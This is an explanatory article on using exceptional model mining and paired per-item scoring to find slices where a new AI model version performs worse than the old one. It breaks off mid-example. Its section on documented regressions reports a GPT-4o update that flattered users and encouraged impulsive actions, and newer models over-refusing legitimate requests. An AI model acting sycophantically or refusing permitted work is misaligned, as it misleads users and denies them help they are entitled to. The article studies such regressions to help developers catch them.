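# Exceptional model mining as a search for behavioural regressions between AI model versions

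## How a better average can hide worse results

Exceptional model mining is a data-mining method that searches a data set for subsets in which a statistical relationship differs from the one in the full data set. Developers could use it to check a new version of an AI model before it replaces the current one. Sheng and Lu (2026) observe in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that developers judge new releases almost entirely by average accuracy. But that average can rise even when answers to some kinds of question get worse. A mining algorithm can search for these kinds of question automatically.

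Suppose a company wants to upgrade the language model behind its customer assistant to a newer version. It gives both versions the same 10,000 test questions. The old version answers 7,000 correctly and the new one 7,300, so the company switches. But the new version is ten percentage points less accurate on the 400 test questions that are about law and written in Portuguese. Customers who ask such questions are now more likely to get a wrong answer, and nobody at the company knows because they compared only the two totals.

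The numbers are invented, but real updates also make some results worse while improving the average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared how successive models graded how well passages answered search queries. One Gemini update agreed with human graders more often overall than its predecessor did, but got wrong 5.7% of the judgements its predecessor had got right.

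### Items, flips and slices

The *old model* is the version in use, and the *new model* is the version meant to replace it. An *item* is one test input given to both models. Each model's answer gets a score, which is 1 or 0 under right-or-wrong grading. The *score difference* on an item is the new model's score minus the old model's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models through these differences. Their mean equals the difference between the two models' average scores, and the individual differences also show which items' scores changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that an experiment must preserve the per-item differences from the start. A company that stored only the figures 7,000 and 7,300 cannot reconstruct them.

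With right-or-wrong grading, the score difference is 0 when both models are right or both are wrong. It is +1 for a *positive flip*, where the old model was wrong and the new one is right, and −1 for a *negative flip*, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. The terms come from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating computer-vision models. Sheng and Lu give an example of a negative flip between two generations of the open-weight Qwen models. A teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with fifteen students per class paying $15 each. The old model gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, the total you get by counting the weekday classes for one day instead of five.

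A single flip like this is weak evidence of anything general, and the overall score doesn't show which behaviour changed. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for testing at a level in between, the *slice*, which is a set of items picked out by a description of the inputs, such as "legal questions in Portuguese". (The mining literature calls it a subgroup.) The description has to refer to the inputs. "Items the new model gets wrong" is useless for deciding which future questions to worry about, because membership depends on the answer. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) writes a slice as a list of conditions that must all hold, for instance subject = law and language = Portuguese, and prefers short lists because people can understand them and act on them.

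A *behavioural regression* is a slice on which the new model's expected score is below the old model's. "Expected" means the average over all inputs that fit the description, including those not in the test set. A lower score on the 400 test questions is evidence about that wider average, but it can mislead. The term comes from software engineering, where regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to language-processing models. This meaning is unrelated to statistical regression, in which a line is fitted to data.

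The regressions are called "behavioural" because the score need not measure correctness. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used AI judges to rate emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 10. One was restraint in giving advice, meaning knowing when to listen instead of proposing solutions. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the rating for restraint fell by 2.44 points, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. Although the average fell rather than rose, and the ratings are split by quality of answer rather than kind of input, a small change in the average still hides a much larger fall in one part of it. A developer could use restraint as the score and search for the kinds of conversation where it fell most.

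### The worked example in full

The table sets out the invented test from the beginning of the section.

| | All items | Legal questions in Portuguese | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 |
| Right under both models | 6,400 | 240 | 6,160 |
| Negative flips | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Positive flips | 900 | 20 | 880 |
| Wrong under both models | 2,100 | 80 | 2,020 |
| Old model's accuracy | 70.0% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
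| New model's accuracy | 73.0% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| Score difference, in points | +3.0 | −10.0 | +3.5 |

The new model loses 600 items and gains 900, which gives the net improvement of 300. Within the slice, it loses 60 and gains 20, so correct answers drop from 300 to 260. Outside the slice, correct answers rise by 340. The slice holds 4% of the items but 10% of the negative flips.

The three score differences in the bottom row obey a simple identity. Divide the test set into slices that do not overlap and that together cover every item. Write *w* for a slice's share of the items and *d* for the mean score difference inside it. The overall score difference *D* is then the size-weighted mean of the slice differences:

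*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

This follows from adding up the per-item differences slice by slice and dividing by the total number of items. In the example, the slice contributes 0.04 × (−10) = −0.4 points and the remainder contributes 0.96 × 3.54 ≈ +3.4 points, for a total of +3.0.

A small slice has little weight in the average, so almost any value of *d* for that slice fits the same total. If the new model had failed all 400 legal questions in Portuguese, the slice would have lost 300 correct answers, and a gain of 600 among the other 9,600 items would still have produced 7,300. That gain is 6.25 points, which is plausible for a new release. More generally, the new model still gets 2,700 items wrong and the total doesn't show which ones, so any slice of up to 2,700 items could consist entirely of errors. The total offers some protection only for very large slices. For example,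 the 400 questions can gain at most 100 correct answers, since the old model already had 300 of them, so an overall gain of 300 guarantees that the other 9,600 items gained at least 200 between them.

The same weighting affects any average over mixed inputs, including the public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, built separate rankings for individual prompts because averaging over users and prompts hides how much performance varies. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that, in one data set of votes, none of eight Claude models reached the overall top twenty, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Another model, minimax-m1, won 138 of its 168 decided comparisons on mathematics, but mathematics prompts made up so little of the data that this barely affected the overall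 ranking. These comparisons are between rival models, but the arithmetic is the same for versions of one model.

### Why this is not Simpson's paradox

The worked example may remind readers of Simpson's paradox, a name researchers sometimes use for any case in which a total and its parts disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. In the classic reversal, every group moves one way and the total moves the other. The worked example is much less surprising, because one group got worse, another got better, and the total landed between them.

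When both models answer the same items, a full reversal cannot happen. The weights in the identity are then the same for both models, so the overall change is a weighted mean of the slice changes and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If every slice got worse, the total got worse. If the total rose by three points, at least one slice in any division of the test set gained three points or more. According to the encyclopedia, a reversal is impossible whenever the ratio of treated to untreated cases is the same in every subpopulation, and giving each item to both models fixes that ratio at one to one.

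Things are different when the two versions receive different mixes of input, as when a company compares them on live traffic during a gradual rollout. Slides by Ronny Kohavi of Microsoft (2009) give a simplified example from website testing. A site with a million visitors a day sends 1% of them to a new page on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and counts how many complete the desired action.

| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
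|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| New page | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new page has a higher completion rate than the old page on each day, but a lower rate over the two days combined. Saturday's visitors were less likely to complete the action whichever page they saw, and they made up nearly all of the new page's audience but only a third of the old page's. For the same reason, an AI model would look worse than it is if it took over most of the traffic just as harder questions started coming in.

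A changing mix can also mislead without a full reversal. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates two million visitors to a fantasy-football site, where a new feature does better with frequent visitors and worse with infrequent ones. An experimenter who assigns 10% of new arrivals to the feature throughout correctly rejects it, but one who raises the share to 50% halfway through wrongly adopts it. According to the post, this is not Simpson's paradox, because the feature's effect runs in opposite directions in the two groups.

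By that stricter standard, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses the name loosely. It compares language models before and after training against one kind of bias. Overall, it finds no harm to their treatment of other attributes, but in ambiguous contexts it finds significant declines for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. Those declines are troubling, but if both versions answered the same questions, the overall result hid them through ordinary cancellation, with gains elsewhere offsetting the losses. Giving both models the same items fixes a misleading input mix, but finding cancelled losses requires breaking the total down.

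### Why fixed categories are not enough

Reporting results by subject and by language as well as overall catches some regressions, but it would miss the one in the example. Suppose the test set contains 2,000 legal questions across all languages and 2,000 Portuguese questions across all subjects, with the 400 Portuguese legal questions counted in both groups. If the other 1,600 questions in each group improve at the same rate as the rest of the test set, each group gains about 57 correct answers on those questions and loses 40 in the slice, for a net gain of about 17, or 0.8 points. The reports would therefore show improvement in both law and Portuguese, even though results on Portuguese legal questions got worse. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives a toy example of the same problem, in which a system is fair on each of two attributes taken separately but unfair on their combination.

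One could add a table crossing subject with language, but the number of crossings grows quickly. Ten attributes with five values each allow 50 slices defined by one attribute, 1,125 defined by two and 15,000 defined by three. It is also hard to know which attributes to record. Perhaps the new model does worse on questions that contain a pasted table, or on very short ones, and nobody labelled those. Chung and colleagues point out that practitioners often lack the expertise to name every weak slice in advance, even after exploring their data at length. Their example is a single classifier that predicts income from census records. Its overall log loss looks acceptable at 0.35, compared with 0.69 for blind guessing. But for the roughly 400 people with doctorates, out of 30,000 in the data, the log loss is 0.56.

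Interactive tools make the manual approach faster. In *Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020), an analyst selects groups of items from charts, combines the selections, and compares several classifiers on the result. An analyst can check a hunch in seconds this way, but still has to come up with the hunch.

An automatic search replaces the hunch with a procedure. The developer first runs both models on the same items, scores every answer and records the score difference for each item. The developer then builds a table of the items' attributes, such as subject, language and length, using other software to extract further attributes from free-text inputs. The algorithm combines attribute values into candidate descriptions, usually starting with single conditions and adding more, and collects the slice of items that matches each description. For each slice it calculates a *quality measure*,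 a number that is higher for slices that are large and deviate strongly from the rest, and uses it to decide which descriptions to extend and which to report. Some of the thousands of slices searched will look bad purely by chance, so the developer finally tests the reported ones on fresh items.

Chung and colleagues describe nearly this procedure for a single model. They call the comparison of two models a "straightforward extension", in which the new model's loss minus the old model's replaces the loss, but they don't pursue it in the rest of their paper. Much of what is known about such searches also comes from work on single classifiers or from data unrelated to AI.

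### Two meanings of "model"

In "old model" and "new model", the word "model" means an AI system. In "exceptional model mining", it means a statistical model, usually called the *target model*, which is a compact summary of data such as an average or a fitted line. The algorithm fits this summary to the data inside each slice and compares it with the same summary fitted to all the data. In *Exceptional model mining*, a doctoral thesis on the method, Duivesteijn (2013) used a regression model, with no AI involved, to find households in the Chinese province of Hunan that did not follow the economic law of demand, by which people buy less of a good as its price rises. Both meanings apply in a chapter of the thesis on finding subgroups where a classifier performs unusually badly or well.

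For behavioural regressions, the target model can be as simple as the mean score difference between the two AI models. In the worked example, this difference is +0.03 over all 10,000 items and −0.10 over the legal questions in Portuguese, and the gap between these values makes the slice exceptional. The search uses only the AI models' scores and never retrains or alters the models.

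## Measuring which items got worse

A search for behavioural regressions relies on both models' scores for each item. If many of the new model's lower scores come from random variation in its answers or from grading mistakes, the algorithm will find patterns in that noise. The scores therefore need checking before the search begins.

### Counting negative flips

The *negative flip rate* is the share of items that are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* calculate it as a share of all items, while Sheng and Lu calculate it as a share of the items the old model got right. In the invented customer-assistant test, the 600 negative flips are 6.0% of all 10,000 items but 8.6% of the 7,000 that the old model got right. For the legal questions in Portuguese, the two rates are 15% and 20%.

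The choice of denominator matters most when the old model was weak, because it had few correct answers to lose, and dividing by all items makes its replacement look safe. Sheng and Lu tested updates on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and found 10 to 17 negative flips per update, or 6% to 10% of all the problems. The old models had solved only 43 to 125 of the problems, so the rate among solved problems was at least 8% and could have been as high as 40%.

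*Positive-Congruent Training* also uses a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate over all items by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate. This product is the negative flip rate expected if the two models' mistakes were independent. In the invented test it is 0.70 × 0.27, or 18.9%, so the relative rate is 6.0 / 18.9, or about 0.32. The new model therefore has about a third as many negative flips as an equally accurate model whose mistakes were independent of the old model's.

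Early measurements showed that flips happen even when a model's overall accuracy stays the same. The same paper compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each classifier was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* found similar rates for BERT, an earlier language model that developers adapted to tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Changing only the random seed used in that adaptation produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items, depending on the task. On one task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but flipped 2.82% of items from right to wrong.

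Answers also change a good deal between versions of chat models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

A negative flip rate above zero is therefore normal and doesn't by itself indicate a behavioural regression, because it leaves out the positive flips. When both rates are computed over all items in the slice, the score difference equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a slice with 5% of each has a score difference of zero. The negative flip rate is still worth reporting next to the score difference, because people who relied on the lost answers will notice the change even if the average score stays the same.

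### Why one answer per item misleads

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, a test that takes one answer from each will still record a negative flip a quarter of the time and a positive flip another quarter. In general, the chance of a negative flip is *p*_old × (1 − *p*_new), where *p* is each model's probability of being right. A single pair of answers can also miss a real loss, because even if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the pair will show a negative flip only 36% of the time.

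Developers can avoid the randomness with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Sheng and Lu used it, so their flips were reproducible. But greedy decoding gives only one answer per item, so it doesn't show how likely other answers were. Users of a product that samples its answers will often see those other answers.

Sampling noise matters more for judging single items than for judging slices. One sampled answer from each model gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of an item's score difference, and the noise partly cancels over many items. If a slice has 400 items and both models have a 50% chance of getting each one right, sampling gives the slice's score difference a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with one answer per model to each item, and 1.1 points with ten. A ten-point drop would stand out either way, but a three-point drop would stand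 out only with repeated sampling.

A developer can estimate the noise by running the same version twice. Chen and colleagues did this with 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. Between two runs, the answers from GPT-3.5's March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and those from its June version on 7.0%. Answers from the March and June versions differed from each other on 27%, far more than sampling could explain.

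### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score changes after therapy, because the score would vary even if the patient stayed the same. The *Reliable Change Index*, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991, divides the change in score by the change that measurement error typically produces. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the index to language model updates, treating each test item as a patient and repeated answers to the item as repeated measurements.

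Let *p* be the share of a model's answers to an item that are correct. The index for the item is:

RCI = (*p*_new − *p*_old) / *S*_diff

*S*_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

SEM is the standard error of measurement for one model. SD is the standard deviation of *p* across all items, and *r* is the reliability, which is close to 1 when repeated measurements agree. To estimate *r*, Cacioli randomly split the ten answers to each item into two halves, measured how well the halves agreed across items, and corrected for each half having only five answers. He repeated this 1,000 times and took the median. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. If the errors are normally distributed with the estimated size, 5% of unchanged items should fall outside those limits.

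For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the two standard errors were 0.058 and 0.062, which gives an *S*_diff of 0.085. If Llama 3 answers a question correctly eight times out of ten and Llama 3.1 five times out of ten, the index is −0.3 / 0.085, or −3.5, so the item counts as reliably deteriorated. Even a change of two answers out of ten would be enough, since 0.2 / 0.085 is 2.4.

This is too lenient for such an item. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is √(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10), or 0.20. The drop is 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The two calculations differ because *S*_diff is a single value for all items. Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 items either right every time or wrong every time. Those items show no sampling noise, so including them makes the shared estimate far lower than the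 noise on items answered correctly about half the time. When both versions have a 50% chance of being right, chance alone produces a gap of two or more answers about half the time, so the index would report a reliable change on about half of such items instead of 5%.

Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies with *p* and suggests a more complex statistical model to handle it. But he reports that using separate error estimates for different levels of difficulty detected reliable change even more often, and concludes that the simpler method is conservative. For items of middling difficulty, the calculation above suggests the opposite.

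### What Cacioli found in two updates

Cacioli used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model answered every question ten times. Both updates raised average accuracy, but accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others.

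| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Gain, in points | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Items left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 270 | 254 |
| Domain with more deteriorated than improved items | Physics | Law |

The excluded items stayed at the floor or ceiling, such as questions that both versions got wrong every time. Among the rest, improvements outnumbered deteriorations by only 51 for Llama and 52 for Qwen. In physics, about two items improved under Llama 3.1 for every three that deteriorated. In law, four improved under Qwen 3 for every five that deteriorated. Item changes in the two model families were only weakly correlated, at 0.11.

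The search is meant to find slices like physics and law, but the evidence that either one got worse is incomplete. Cacioli's statistical test shows that the mix of improved, unchanged and deteriorated items differs between domains. It doesn't test whether the score in physics or law fell. Counting items also ignores how much each item's score changed, so a domain's average score could rise even if more of its items deteriorated than improved.

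The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The table lists 321 improved and 270 deteriorated items, a total of 591, but elsewhere the paper reports 426 reliably changed items, or 21.3% of the full 2,000. The percentages for the full set imply about 220 improved and 206 deteriorated.

This discrepancy affects Cacioli's check against chance. He shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recorded how many items then counted as improved or deteriorated. For Llama, both 321 and 270 were above 229, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen, the 95th percentile was 299, so the 306 improved items were just above it but the 254 deteriorated items were below it. Cacioli concludes that shuffling alone could have produced that many deteriorations.

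The thresholds suggest that each shuffle swapped an item's ten answers from one version as a block with the ten from the other, which can reverse the direction of a change but not alter its size. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changed items gives a 95th percentile of about 299, which matches the reported threshold. For 426 Llama items, the same method gives about 230, again very close to the reported threshold. If this is what Cacioli did, the check can show whether one direction is more common than the other, but not whether the changes exceed sampling noise. The Llama threshold would also have come from the smaller tally, and the counts above it from the larger one. On the smaller tally, neither 220 nor 206 would exceed the threshold.

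The size of the changes is better evidence. Among Qwen's reliably changed items, the median change was 0.90, so at least half moved by nine or ten answers out of ten. Chance would almost never produce a shift that large. Llama's median was 0.50, which is weaker evidence, especially for items in the middle of the accuracy range. Items with high initial accuracy mostly got worse, and items with low initial accuracy mostly improved. This is partly regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones.

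Cacioli also compared the index with greedy decoding on 1,997 items for the Llama pair. The index found no reliable change on 83 (25%) of the 329 items that flipped under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding showed no flip on 179 (42%) of the 425 items on which the index found a reliable change. The 83 items are about 5% of all the items on which the index found no reliable change, not 25% as the paper's abstract says. Some of the 179 changes that greedy decoding appeared to miss may not be real, because the index overstates change on items of medium difficulty.

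Cacioli recommends taking at least three sampled answers per item. A developer can then use the difference between the two versions' shares of correct answers as the item's score difference. This keeps the size of each change, which labels such as "improved" and "deteriorated" do not record.

### Behaviours without a right answer

An item's score can also record whether a model refused a request, flattered the user or followed a format. The developer then has to decide which direction counts as worse. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer directly, and the share it answered fell from 21% in March 2023 to 5% in June. On the opinion-poll questions, its response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. A developer might welcome the extra caution on sensitive questions, but the drop on poll questions would be a serious loss for a researcher who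 uses the model to simulate survey answers.

When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, the newer model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. A score that only records refusals would treat both changes alike. The developer can instead give a model 1 for refusing a malicious request or helping with a legitimate one, and 0 otherwise. The search could then find a slice of legitimate requests that the new model wrongly refuses, even if its refusals improved overall.

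Refusals also complicate tests of ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Claude Fable 5 refused a question, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place, and independent testers scored these cases differently. Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so scores on those topics depended almost entirely on the scoring rule.

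### When the grader favours one version

Grading errors do little harm to a comparison if they affect both versions equally. If a grader marks both models five points too low, the difference between them is still correct. More generally, for a slice or a whole test:

measured difference = true difference + (grading error on the new model − grading error on the old model)

The grader can misjudge which items got worse if it reacts to something else that changed between versions, such as length or layout. Taking more answers per item doesn't help, because the grader makes the same mistake each time.

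Chen and colleagues' coding test shows how large this effect can be. They sent GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems directly to an automatic judge, which ran the code. The pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made otherwise working programs fail. Once the researchers removed all text that wasn't code, the pass rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. The formatting had lowered the June pass rate by 60 points, making a gain of 18 points look like a loss of 42.

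The 42-point loss is false if the developer wants to measure programming ability. But the prompt had asked for code only, and software that runs the model's output without cleaning it would have broken. A developer can record two scores, one for whether the raw answer runs and one for whether the code works after cleaning, and search each separately.

Format can also create an apparent gain. The researchers used GPT-4 in a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one March case, the model found the right answer but didn't use the expected format, so the program could not read it. The low March score therefore partly reflected a formatting problem, and some of the later gain may have come from fixing it.

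AI judges and user ratings can also be biased towards a style. A judge biased towards long answers would score a wordier new version higher even if its answers were no better. Before trusting a candidate slice, a developer can grade a sample of its items by a different method and check whether the score difference has the same sign.

### The prime-number dispute

The best-known claim that a language model had got worse came from an early version of Chen and colleagues' study. They asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the model answered 97.6% correctly in March 2023 and 2.4% in June.

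All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. The reply *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested both versions on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller whole numbers. It found that the March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version that it was composite. The apparent collapse came largely from this change in the default guess. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and on this balanced test GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

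| Numbers tested | March | June | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| Primes plus Chen and colleagues' composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Primes plus the reply's composites | About 50% | About 50% | About 0 |

The last row follows from the reply's description of the guesses, since a model that always gives the same answer gets half of a balanced test right. The two balanced tests gave different results because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, and the researchers' examples show the March version correctly identifying such numbers as composite. The reply left out every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

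On the revised test, the June version got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got 70.4% of the composites right to score 84.0% overall. The June version would then be about 95 points worse on primes and 29 points better on composites. A search would correctly report primes as a regression, but anyone who saw only that slice might conclude that the model had lost the ability to recognise them. When all the items in a slice have the same correct answer, the developer should also check items with the opposite answer.

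The reply argues that GPT-4's behaviour had changed while its underlying capability had not. It also argues that even the March version only appeared to do the calculation, listing possible divisors without testing them. Chen and colleagues' revised results partly support a different reading. Asking the March version to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, so the written reasoning seems to have helped. The June version mostly didn't follow the instruction. Its replies averaged about four characters, and its accuracy stayed at 51%.

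Either way, users were worse off, because a prompt that had worked in March no longer worked in June. Test scores measure that kind of behavioural change, but they can't show whether the model could still have solved the problem with a different prompt.

### Regressions that laboratories have documented

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard tests had generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no pre-release test specifically measured sycophancy.

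OpenAI's scores did not measure the behaviour that got worse, so no search of them could have found this regression. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it later noted that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A search that scored conversations by these ratings could have reported the most flattering ones as improvements.

Laboratories find some regressions by reporting scores for fixed categories. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking was about as safe overall as its predecessor, but slightly worse on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the overall score on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations, fell by only 1.3 points from GPT-5.2 Instant. But the model got 10.1 points worse at handling possible emergencies, especially at judging when to ask for more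 information before referring someone to care. It got 4.4 points better at asking for missing information in general.

The same system card also shows why the size of a drop is not enough to establish a regression. The share of acceptable responses fell by 6.0 points on sexual content and by 7.1 points on graphic violence, but OpenAI described the larger drop as having low statistical significance. The card gives no item counts for these categories, so readers can't check that judgement. The self-harm score fell by 2.8 points in the main safety test, but a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses.

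A product can also get worse while the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its messages short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to be brief, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, the instruction lowered performance by 3% on one of them.

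A paired comparison also works for such changes if the "old model" and "new model" include the instructions and settings around the AI system. But the items must cover the conditions in which a regression appears. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. A test set of only fresh sessions would have missed it. Even with some idle sessions in the test set, a search could not have described the affected slice without a column recording idle time.

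## How exceptional model mining works

Exceptional model mining extends an older method called *subgroup discovery*, which searches for slices where a single variable behaves unusually. An item's score is a single variable, so subgroup discovery is enough for many searches on AI models. It also has the three parts that every later version shares: descriptions, a target and a quality measure.

### Subgroup discovery

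Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD*, trace subgroup discovery to work by Klösgen in 1996 and Wrobel in 1997. The aim is to find groups within a population that are as large as possible and in which a property of interest has the most unusual distribution. In an example from Duivesteijn, the property is whether a person develops lung cancer, and a search could return smokers, who develop it more often than average.

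One column in the table of items is the *target*, which holds the property of interest. The other columns are *descriptors*, which supply the conditions that describe slices. The user usually sets a minimum number of items per slice and a maximum number of conditions. The algorithm returns a ranked list of the highest-scoring descriptions it finds within those limits.

### Trading size against deviation

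Extreme results are easy to find in tiny slices, so a quality measure has to weigh how unusual a slice is against how many items it contains. A common choice is *weighted relative accuracy*:

WRAcc = share of items in the slice × (target rate in the slice − target rate overall)

In the invented customer-assistant test, the target could be a wrong answer from the new model. The model gets 27% of all 10,000 questions wrong, and 35% of the 400 legal questions in Portuguese. The slice's weighted relative accuracy is 0.04 × 0.08, or 0.0032. Multiplied by 10,000, this means the slice contains 32 more errors than the 108 it would have at the overall rate. The measure ranges only from −0.25 to 0.25, according to course slides from LIACS, Leiden University's computer science institute. A slice reaches 0.25 only if it contains half of all items and exactly matches the target cases.

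Atzmueller, in *Subgroup Discovery*, a 2015 review, gives a more general form:

quality = *n*^α × (target rate in the slice − target rate overall)

Here *n* is the number of items in the slice and α is a number from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1 gives the same ranking as weighted relative accuracy, while setting it to 0 ignores slice size. The table compares the Portuguese legal questions with two other invented slices.

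| Slice | Items | Wrong | Error rate | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions in Portuguese with a pasted table | 25 | 14 | 56% | **0.29** | 1.45 | 7.25 |
| Legal questions in Portuguese | 400 | 140 | 35% | 0.08 | **1.60** | 32 |
| Questions over 200 words | 3,000 | 870 | 29% | 0.02 | 1.10 | **60** |

Which slice ranks first depends on α. The Portuguese legal questions rank first only if α is between about 0.46 and 0.69. The middle setting, α = 0.5, ranks slices by how many standard errors separate each one from the overall rate, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

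Duivesteijn finds it odd to multiply by *n*, since that factor is largest for a slice covering the whole data set. He describes an alternative weight, the entropy of the split between a slice and the remaining items:

entropy = −*w* log₂ *w* − (1 − *w*) log₂(1 − *w*)

where *w* is the slice's share of the items. This weight is 1 when the slice contains half the data and falls towards 0 as the slice becomes very small or very large. Applied to the three slices above, it also puts the Portuguese legal questions first.

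Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to building any single trade-off between size and deviation into the score. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, they look for the slice that deviates most at each minimum size, so that the analyst can see the options and choose. Among the three slices in the table, a minimum of 25 items would select the questions with a pasted table, a minimum of 100 the Portuguese legal questions, and a minimum of 1,000 the long questions.

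They also show that weighting by size doesn't make a noisy estimate reliable. In a simulation, a slice with 8% of the data truly deviated and another with 15% did not. With 30 items from the deviating slice and about 56 from the other, a size-weighted score ranked the ordinary slice higher in more than 20% of trials. That score compared entire distributions, which are harder to estimate than averages, so a measure like the one in the table may have a lower error rate.

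Their own method divides the data into regions where the target behaves uniformly and then combines regions until the slice is large enough. It had the best average rank across 19 data sets. But its slices can join several descriptions with "or", which makes them harder to read than a single list of conditions.

A target can also be a number rather than a yes or no. The formula stays the same, with averages in place of rates.

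### From one target to a target model

A single target can't capture a change in how two variables are related, so *Exceptional Model Mining* (Leman, Feelders and Knobbe, 2008) replaces it with a target model that covers several variables. The algorithm fits this model separately to the items inside and outside each candidate slice, then compares the two fits. Columns in the target model can't be used to describe the slices.

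Leman and colleagues illustrated this with 546 houses sold in Windsor, Canada, in the summer of 1987. Their target model was a straight line that predicts a house's price from the size of its lot. For all the houses together, the line was:

price = 34,136 + 6.60 × lot size

Each extra unit of land therefore went with a price $6.60 higher on average. Ten other columns, including the number of bathrooms and whether the house had a driveway, were available for descriptions. To score a slice, the algorithm calculated:

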